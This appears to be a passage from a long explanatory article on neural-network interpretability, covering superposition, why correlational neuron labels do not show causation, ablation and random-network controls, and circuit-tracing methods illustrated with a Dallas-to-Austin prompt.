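Results for small models are less favourable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories. In one, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, then used each description to distinguish 10 passages that activated the neuron from 10 that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, 66.7% for an ordinary model as wide as the sparse one, and 50% for guessing. The gap between these scores and the 95% for Qwen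 could be due to the size of the models, the simpler descriptions or the choice of passages.

Descriptions may also fail because they cover only when a neuron is active, and not what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined these additions by using the Jacobian lens to turn each neuron's output vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

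Since *w* never changes, a neuron that served two unrelated concepts would have to write some of both every time it activated. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against heavy mixing in neurons' outputs, although a ranked list of words could miss weaker components of a vector. The finding doesn't make activations easier to interpret without context. A developer who sees only a high activation for the "John" neuron can't tell whether the text is about hacking or the Bible.

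### Where the compression happens

Superposition can occur in some parts of a model and not in others, so the two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models near the limit of their capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 vectors of that length can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap in the stream, even if each neuron has only one job. But within the MLP, each neuron has its own number.

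Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, like the errors in the three-feature example when two features were present. A model could correct such errors, but the corrections would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors also points to the VPD method, which found fewer active components in a model's MLPs than the MLPs had neurons. If VPD finds all the components, the MLPs don't need to represent more components than they have neurons.

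The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues fit this distinction quite well. They apply ReLU only after expanding *h* again, so *h* resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. But the same work shows that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, which is closer to what neurons do. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* casts doubt on another apparent example of computation in superposition, a toy model that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The paper traced the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the mixing.

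The best evidence for superposition in neurons comes from the sparse model trained on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense set of neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse ones, whose meanings they could check. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. Cammarata's experiment with ten neurons had the opposite result, but that network was free to learn broader categories. The dense neurons couldn't do this because they had to imitate a network that made finer distinctions. The experiment proves that neurons can hold superposed features when training requires it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does.

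*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026), by Anthropic researchers, still starts from the older view that neurons are polysemantic and that learned features are a way to separate their roles. It also describes a problem that would remain even if each neuron had a single role. Any two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream can appear connected only because their vectors overlap there. Such a connection may be useless or even harmful to the model, and someone reading the weights could mistake it for part of the mechanism.

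Learned features also have weaknesses. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the sparse model, where the correct answer was known. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the closest learned feature to each real neuron scored 0.465 on average. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709. According to 高, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons.

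Both sides also assume that a direction in the activations represents a concept and that the length along that direction represents the concept's intensity. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Two other vectors each made the model perform one task, but adding their sum made it perform an unrelated one. Because Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, they may not resemble anything the model produces by itself. The results are still a reason to test a neuron's description at several strengths.

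### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Even accurate descriptions of every neuron might not explain a model's answer. Shone and Dunlap studied how language models recall facts and found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds the fact. But the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, so someone could follow how the model recalls a fact by reading the descriptions of several neurons together, though not from one description alone.

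In older image classifiers, neurons that can be named may not be the best units for an explanation. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet's channels with random mixtures of them, which are not the strongest alternative. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components accounted for more of the network's function and were easier for people to understand.

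Another doubt is whether explanations are tested on the right texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should be judged on cases where reading the prompt is not enough. The proposed tests use gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. Average loss and detection against random text don't cover these cases, and a neuron that behaves predictably on ordinary text may be less predictable in them.

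Some critics think the essay raises expectations far too high. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch (newsroomamerica.com, 2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a list of what most neurons respond to leaves out nearly everything about how they interact.

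Practical tasks are a more modest test because they don't require a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the model changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Single neurons can therefore be useful without an autoencoder, at least where a developer already knows which behaviour to look for.

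## Why a pattern in activations does not show a cause

A neuron that helps detect harmful text may not cause a model to produce it. A label such as "floppy ears" or "days of the week" describes which inputs activate a unit. To find the cause of a wrong answer, a developer needs to know whether changing the unit's activation would change the answer. Statisticians write these two questions differently, and the difference explains why a developer who relies on a correct label can still look in the wrong part of a network.

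### Observing a unit and setting it

Let *a* be a unit's activation and *y* the network's output. P(*y* | *a*) is the probability of *y* among the inputs that give the unit activation *a*. One can estimate it by running many inputs and counting how often *y* occurs among those that give *a*. P(*y* | do(*a*)) is the probability of *y* when an experimenter sets the activation to *a* on every input and lets the rest of the network run normally.

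*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations in one layer accurately predict whether the model will refuse. Those activations need not cause the refusal. An earlier layer may have detected something else, such as a hostile tone, that leads to both the activations and, by a separate route, the refusal.

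A network with two units is enough to show this. Let *C* be 1 if a photograph contains snow and 0 if it doesn't. Units *A* and *B* both copy *C*, and the score for "ski resort" is

*y* = 2*B* + 0*A*.

| Situation | *C* | *A* | *B* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow, observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow, observed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Snow, *A* set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Snow, *B* set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
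| No snow, *A* set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the two observed rows, *y* always equals 2*A*, so *A* predicts the score perfectly and P(*y* = 2 | *A* = 1) is 1. But setting *A* to zero does not change the score. If half of all photographs contain snow, P(*y* = 2 | do(*A* = 1)) is 0.5, the same as without any intervention, while P(*y* = 2 | do(*B* = 1)) is 1. The formulas *y* = 2*A*, *y* = 2*B* and *y* = *A* + *B* all fit every observed photograph, and only the interventions distinguish them.

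Attribution would also give the right answer. The gradient of *y* is 0 with respect to *A* and 2 with respect to *B*, because it depends on the network's weights, not on which activations occur together. The estimate is exact here because the network is linear.

Collecting more photographs does not show whether the unit causes the label. Suppose that 80% of the photographs that activate some unit get the label "ski resort". With 100 such photographs, the estimate of this share has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With a million, the error shrinks to 0.04 points. But the estimate converges to P(*y* | *a*), which may be far from P(*y* | do(*a*)). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the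 effects of interventions.

Neural networks are easier to study than patients or economies in that a researcher can record every unit. A regression that included both *A* and *B* could attribute the effect to *B*, but only if the sample contained photographs on which the two differed and the analyst had thought to include *B*, one of thousands of units. Setting *A* to zero and rerunning the network is simpler.

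### From a response to an explanation

People often move from "this unit responds to snow" to stronger statements without noticing the extra assumptions.

A unit that responds to snow does not necessarily represent snow. Saying that a unit represents snow usually means that its activation carries information about snow itself, not about something that accompanies it, such as large white areas. Ten times as many holiday photographs would not separate the two, because they would contain the same white areas. Photographs of white walls and of snow at night could separate them, because each shows one without the other. The images used to label a unit can also be misleading, as in the networks that Geirhos and colleagues built to give false visualizations.

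The next step is to infer that the model uses a unit's representation of snow because the unit represents snow. This inference fails for unit *A*, which represents snow perfectly but does not affect the output. The descriptions in catalogues such as Neuronpedia do not justify this inference either. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a good description predicts when a feature will be active on new text but does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

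An intervention can show that the network used a unit on certain inputs, but not that the unit explains the behaviour in general. The network may use other units to give the same label to photographs of a ski resort in summer, with chairlifts and no snow. In the refusal example, changing some activations might make the model refuse every harmful request in a test set. According to Joshi and colleagues, this would not show that the researchers had found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the change would work against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

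### Whether selective units matter

Researchers can test the step from "represents" to "uses" by checking whether the units with the clearest responses are also the ones whose removal does the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with a measure they adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ).

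Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Researchers set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and removing any one of many highly selective units had little effect. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was again no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

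The negative correlation may come partly from pooling the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, while ablations do more damage in early layers, so a negative correlation could appear even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relation and that later layers showed none.

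They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on images synthesised to activate a single unit, may be misleading. They noted that their study was limited because it measured selectivity for whole classes and not for features such as fur or wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They used AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. Removing a unit in the last convolutional layer that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. An average drop of 0.2 points means the class drops add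 up to about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them.

Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half the units in that layer, when removed, lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points. But each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 noisy drops will be well above zero by chance. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units. Removing single units did more damage to individual classes, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

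The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the unit's largest effect on a single class fairly well. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would damage most, using the unit's overlap scores with labelled concepts, like those in *Network Dissection*. Trained on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested on two others, it was right for 38.67% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A unit's responses are thus valuable evidence of what it does, but predictions based on them were still wrong for most units.

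Both studies removed units from trained networks, so neither could show whether a network needs to learn selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection and adds that removing one unit at a time can be misleading when units are redundant. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the loss that discouraged selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse.

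In a language model, the effect of one neuron may be too small to rank. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that estimated the causal importance of neurons for reasoning separately on each half of a set of texts. For single neurons, the rank correlation between the two halves was 0.059, so a ranking from one half was almost useless for predicting the other. For groups of about 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781.

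### Removing sets of units from classifiers and generators

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units in groups. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier also trained on Places. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell that class from all others on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on training images when each was removed alone, then removed the top units together and measured accuracy on new images.

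| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

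Removing a few units almost destroyed one ability and left the others nearly intact, which is strong evidence that the network uses those units for that ability. But Bau and colleagues chose the units by ablation and only afterwards looked up what they responded to. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a unit chosen for its "snow" label would matter for recognizing ski resorts.

Bau and colleagues' second experiment did start from labels. It used an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of churches and their surroundings. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they cannot detect trees in it, but their activations can coincide with the places where trees later appear. The researchers chose the 20 units in one layer whose activations coincided best with the locations of trees, removed them and generated 10,000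 pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them.

The units found through their labels therefore do help to draw trees. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other parts of the generator must draw trees too. In a similar generator trained on kitchens, the activation of a window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but that generator also often drew windows while the unit was inactive.

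Bau and colleagues also forced units on, setting 20 door units to a high activation at one position after another. A door appeared when the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and its size and style suited the surroundings. The same intervention produced almost no doors in the sky or on trees. The units therefore cause doors only in some contexts, which a test restricted to buildings would not have shown.

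Similar experiments have been done on language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used attribution to select neurons that seemed to matter for a task, then tested the selection by ablating those neurons in six models. Removing neurons selected for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but disrupted tasks in other areas, such as arithmetic and social reasoning, by less than 0.5%. The models could still reason but made grammatical errors.

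Another approach selects neurons by comparing models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model, have a close match in GPT-2. These are 7% of the neurons in Pythia-160M's MLPs. Setting them to zero harmed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. In this case, a pattern found by observation did point to neurons that the model's predictions depend on. The comparison with other neurons is needed because removing any 2,672 neurons could do some harm.

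### A chip whose workings are known

Nobody fully understands how VGG-16 recognises ski resorts, so it is hard to say how much these methods miss. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, as it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains, several of which resemble those used on neural networks.

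To find out what each transistor responds to, Jonas and Kording compared how often it switched on with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong, orderly relation, such as switching on most often at one level of brightness. In a neural network, these would have looked like brightness detectors. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they displayed have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. They suspect the relation reflects differences between stages of the game, in which case the stage would be *C*, influencing both the transistor and the screen.

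They also disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 belong to general parts such as adders, which one game happens to need as it starts and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The intervention correctly showed that a transistor was necessary for a game under these conditions, but it didn't show that running that game was the transistor's function.

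More data would not have helped, because the simulation already recorded the state of the entire chip, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second. When Jonas and Kording applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all the transistors at once, some of the resulting groups followed the chip's clock and others followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

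The comparison with neural networks is limited because a transistor is a standard part that engineers use for every purpose, while training can make a unit specialise in beds or waterfalls. We therefore can't infer from the study how often a clear response in a trained network is misleading. The chip also did little during the study, since it only started up three games. Jonas and Kording argue that disabling transistors would be more informative if the chip performed a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. Their results do show that clear responses, and even clean ablation results, can come from a system in which no part has the function that those responses or results suggest.

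### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Another way to check a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals were related to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and demonstrates it on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

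The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activation vectors of each sentence. It then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive reviews. Several correlations were nominally significant, which is to be expected, because about 30 of every 600 unrelated directions will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these findings.

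In the same network, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance. Random layers scramble the vectors for "excellent" and "awful" but don't make them identical, so a probe can still learn to tell them apart. Sentiment really can be read from the activations, even though the network has not learned anything about it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

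| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | A correlation that disappears with new sentences |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | One word as the label for a polysemantic unit |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | *y* = 2*A* and *y* = 2*B* in the snow network |
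| Mismatch of measure and claim | The number answers a different question from the one in the conclusion | A probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes sentiment |

More data from the same source reduces only estimation error. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. Non-identifiability also affects interventions, because two redundant pathways can each be sufficient for the same output.

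As a first remedy, the paper proposes a test against randomised networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *N* copies with random weights, and computes a score *T* for each, such as a probe's accuracy. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies with *T* at least as high as in the trained network) / (*N* + 1).

If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The smallest possible *p* with 100 copies is 1/101.

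With 100 random copies, the test changed how the probe results could be interpreted in three cases. For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies, though later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third case tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. A probe predicting latitude and longitude from the word vectors at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation. After the random layers, it explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

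The test measures what training has added, so a layer that fails it may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is present in the word vectors and survives random layers. Which part of the training is measured depends on the control. In the experiment on places, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison isolates the contribution of the later layers. Passing the test is only a minimal requirement, as the paper acknowledges. Unit *A* in the snow network would pass easily, since a random network would rarely contain a perfect snow detector, but the output would still not depend on that unit.

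Random controls also help in evaluating catalogues of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and another test measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The descriptions can be accurate even for a random model, because a given word always enters the model as the same vector and a feature may respond to that word alone.

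In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness as well as comparing with random models. They accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and object only to using average scores as proof of that.

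In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values, and in another they could move only slightly from their starting values. Such restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their features' descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did as well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing features alters a chosen fact in the model's output and leaves other facts unchanged. So even a successful intervention on a feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own building blocks.

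### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A feature's label on a catalogue page usually comes from the text that activates it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the weights instead. A feature's encoder weights *w* determine when it is active, and its direction *d* is what it writes when active. The two need not concern the same thing. For example, a feature that is active inside brackets might make a closing bracket more likely, or it might help the model attend to the opening one from later words. Its top-activating examples would be the same in both cases.

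Liu and Deng calculate one score for each side. The writing score of a token is *u*ₜ · *d*, as in the lists of promoted tokens on catalogue pages, but they first normalise *d* as the model would. The reading score is the counterpart at the input:

reading score of token *t* = *w* · *e*ₜ

Here *e*ₜ is the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if the scores are concentrated on few tokens. By this definition, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models have a coherent writing side. This fraction depends on the thresholds, but the pattern across layers was stable when Liu and Deng varied them.

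The difference between what features read and what they write is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses different vectors for tokens at its input and its output. In the early layers, many features read a coherent group of tokens, but almost none write one. By the last layer, more than half write a coherent group and very few read one. An early feature that recognises a word therefore usually does something more complex than promote that word.

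Some features influence attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens each token draws on. An attention head computes a query from one token's vector and a key from another's, and their dot product sets how strongly the first attends to the second. Liu and Deng multiply each feature's direction *d* by the next layer's query and key weights, which shows how the feature would affect attention there. A feature can have a precise role in attention without favouring any recognisable token. Its catalogue page would then show no coherent list of promoted tokens and no sign of what the feature does.

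One experiment tested predictions made from the weights by setting single features to zero on the text that activates them most. If *z* is the feature's activation and *d* is its direction, the intervention do(*z* = 0) subtracts *z* × *d* from the layer's activations. For features that write to a coherent set of tokens, the experiment measured how much removing the feature changed the logit of the top token. It compared this with the change after removing another feature from the same layer that was active at the same position but had no coherent tokens. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. Its median logit changes were 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. Removing features with a predicted role in attention also changed attention more than removing their counterparts, typically at least 9 times as much.

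The result for logits follows partly from arithmetic. If a feature with activation 10 has a writing score of 0.3 for a token, removing it lowers that token's logit by about 3 through the direct path alone. The experiment confirms that later layers do not usually cancel this effect. But it used only the text on which each feature is strongest, and Liu and Deng point out that the intervention doesn't test the reading scores. Their method also describes only links to the input, the output and the next attention layer, so a feature that acts mainly through other parts of the model would remain unexplained.

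### Why observation still comes first

Observation is still needed to choose which units to intervene on and to interpret the results. A layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, so Bau and colleagues could not have found their tree units by trying every set. They used the units' overlap with trees to choose which set to try. The correct guesses for 39% of units in the study by Zhou and colleagues also show how much observation can narrow a search. An ablation may show that a unit matters for bedrooms and youth hostels, but the top-activating photographs are needed to suggest that the reason is beds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, since such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

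Observation can also refute some hypotheses. If a neuron stays inactive on even one sentence about Thursday, the claim that it responds to all days of the week is false. If a channel's activation is zero everywhere in a photograph, setting it to zero changes nothing, so its activity cannot have produced the label. But a missing correlation does not refute a causal claim. If the output of the snow network were *y* = *A* − *B*, it would be zero for every photograph, because *A* and *B* are always equal, and so would show no relation to *A*. Setting *A* to zero on a snowy photograph would still change the output to −1.

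P(*y* | *a*) is the right quantity for some purposes. Someone who only wants a warning before the network answers "ski resort" can watch *A*, which predicts the answer as well as *B* does. The warning will work as long as snow drives both units. If further training changes *A* but not *B*, the warning will start to fail even though the network's answers stay the same.

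## Combining inspection with interventions

Predicting a network's answer is enough for a warning, but a developer who wants to correct the answer has to find the units that produce it. Inspection and interventions can be combined to find them, as the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" illustrates. A good language model continues with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". The output is the same either way, so the two routes can be distinguished only by their activations. Suppose a catalogue lists several units as "Texas" units, and they are active when the model reads "Dallas".

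### Four operations on one prompt

To ablate these units, a program runs the prompt once and records the probability of "Austin", then runs it again with the units set to zero or an average value and lets the later layers compute as usual. The change in probability shows whether the model needs the units for this answer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a group of neurons that a program had labelled "Dallas Texas". Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Oklahoma City is the capital of a neighbouring state, so the ablation seems to have weakened the information about which state was needed but not the information that the answer should be a capital. This fits the two-step route better than a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

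Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure in three steps. For the Dallas prompt, these would be to run the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", store the activations of the chosen units, and run the Dallas prompt with the stored values inserted. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", those units carry information about the state. The patch has to be small to be informative. Replacing the entire activation vector for "Dallas" before the first layer would also give "Sacramento", but only because it is equivalent to typing a different city.

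Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, to find out whether the units can control the answer. A program can add a multiple of a direction *d* to a layer's activation vector *h*:

*h* ← *h* + *αd*

An intervention can multiply a single neuron's activation by *α*, which adds more or less of the neuron's output vector. Setting *α* to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 ablates the neuron. Arora and colleagues steered neuron 8079 in layer 23 of the same Llama model, whose description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They varied *α* from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. On most of them, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

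The fourth operation, circuit tracing, estimates how much each unit contributed to later units and to the output, and draws the contributions as a graph. The graph shows an estimated route, such as the units through which the word "Dallas" led to "Austin". Because the route is an estimate, researchers use the other three operations to check it.

### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that uses a method from Anthropic to trace circuits in language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library needs a transcoder for each layer, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. The transcoders' features become the nodes of the circuit graph. In one variant, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

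The program first runs the prompt through the original model. It records how strongly each token attends to the others, the factors by which the model rescales its vectors, and the true output of each MLP. It then holds the attention and the rescaling at these recorded values. With both fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. In the simplest case, where an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t* are at the same token, the contribution is

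contribution of *s* to *t* = *f*ₛ × (*d*ₛ · *w*ₜ),

where *f*ₛ is the activation of *s*, *d*ₛ is the direction it writes, and *w*ₜ contains the weights with which *t* reads, after rescaling. If *f*ₛ is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2. One backward pass from *t*, the calculation that produces gradients, yields the contributions of all earlier nodes at once. The program repeats this for other features and for the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if these already cover 95% of the probability.

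The transcoders do not reproduce the MLPs exactly. The program adds an error node for each difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's output, so that the sums match the original model on this prompt. Suppose the input to a feature is 5, with 2 from an earlier feature, 1.5 from the word "Dallas" and 1.5 from error nodes. The graph then accounts for 70% of that input, and the source of the rest is unknown. Hanna and colleagues warn that the graph may miss important mechanisms when error nodes supply much of the total.

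The attention, the rescaling factors and the final probabilities come from the original model, while the features and the connections between them come from the substitute. The contributions are exact for the substitute with everything else frozen, but not necessarily for the original model. Because the attention is frozen, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas". In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B to Neuronpedia. These graphs also have nodes for attention, which list the pairs of features that made one token attend to another.

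A full graph is too dense to read, so the program prunes it to the nodes and edges that carry most of the influence on the output. On Neuronpedia, users can do all of this in a browser. They type a prompt, click on a node, and see its strongest inputs and outputs beside its top-activating examples. They can pin nodes that seem important, group those with similar roles into a "supernode", and name it. These names are based on the same examples as catalogue labels and can be wrong for the same reasons. Each graph describes a single prompt, whereas Summit's graphs describe a whole class of images. Hanna and colleagues regard combining several single-prompt graphs into one account of a task as an open problem.

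For the Dallas prompt, the graph of Gemma-2-2B contained features for Texas between the city and the answer. The same sentence about Oakland produced features for California. To check that these features matter, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value while the model processed the Dallas prompt.

| Next word | Before | After |
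|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in the top five | 11.2% |

The result is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not lead to Sacramento. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on these features. Transcoder features are never negative, so no text could produce a multiple of −4, and the California features were also far stronger than usual. Ablating the Texas features alone, or patching in the California features at their ordinary strength, would better measure the features' normal role.

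### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders introduce errors that the model does not have. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, avoided these errors by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. They also measured how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. They tested this on unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". The score *m* is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

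A circuit *C* is a set of neurons, each at a particular token. To test it, the program sets all the other neurons to their average activations and computes the score again. Two ratios describe the result:

faithfulness = (*m* with only *C* intact − *m* with no neuron intact) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with no neuron intact)

completeness = (*m* with only the rest intact − *m* with no neuron intact) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with no neuron intact)

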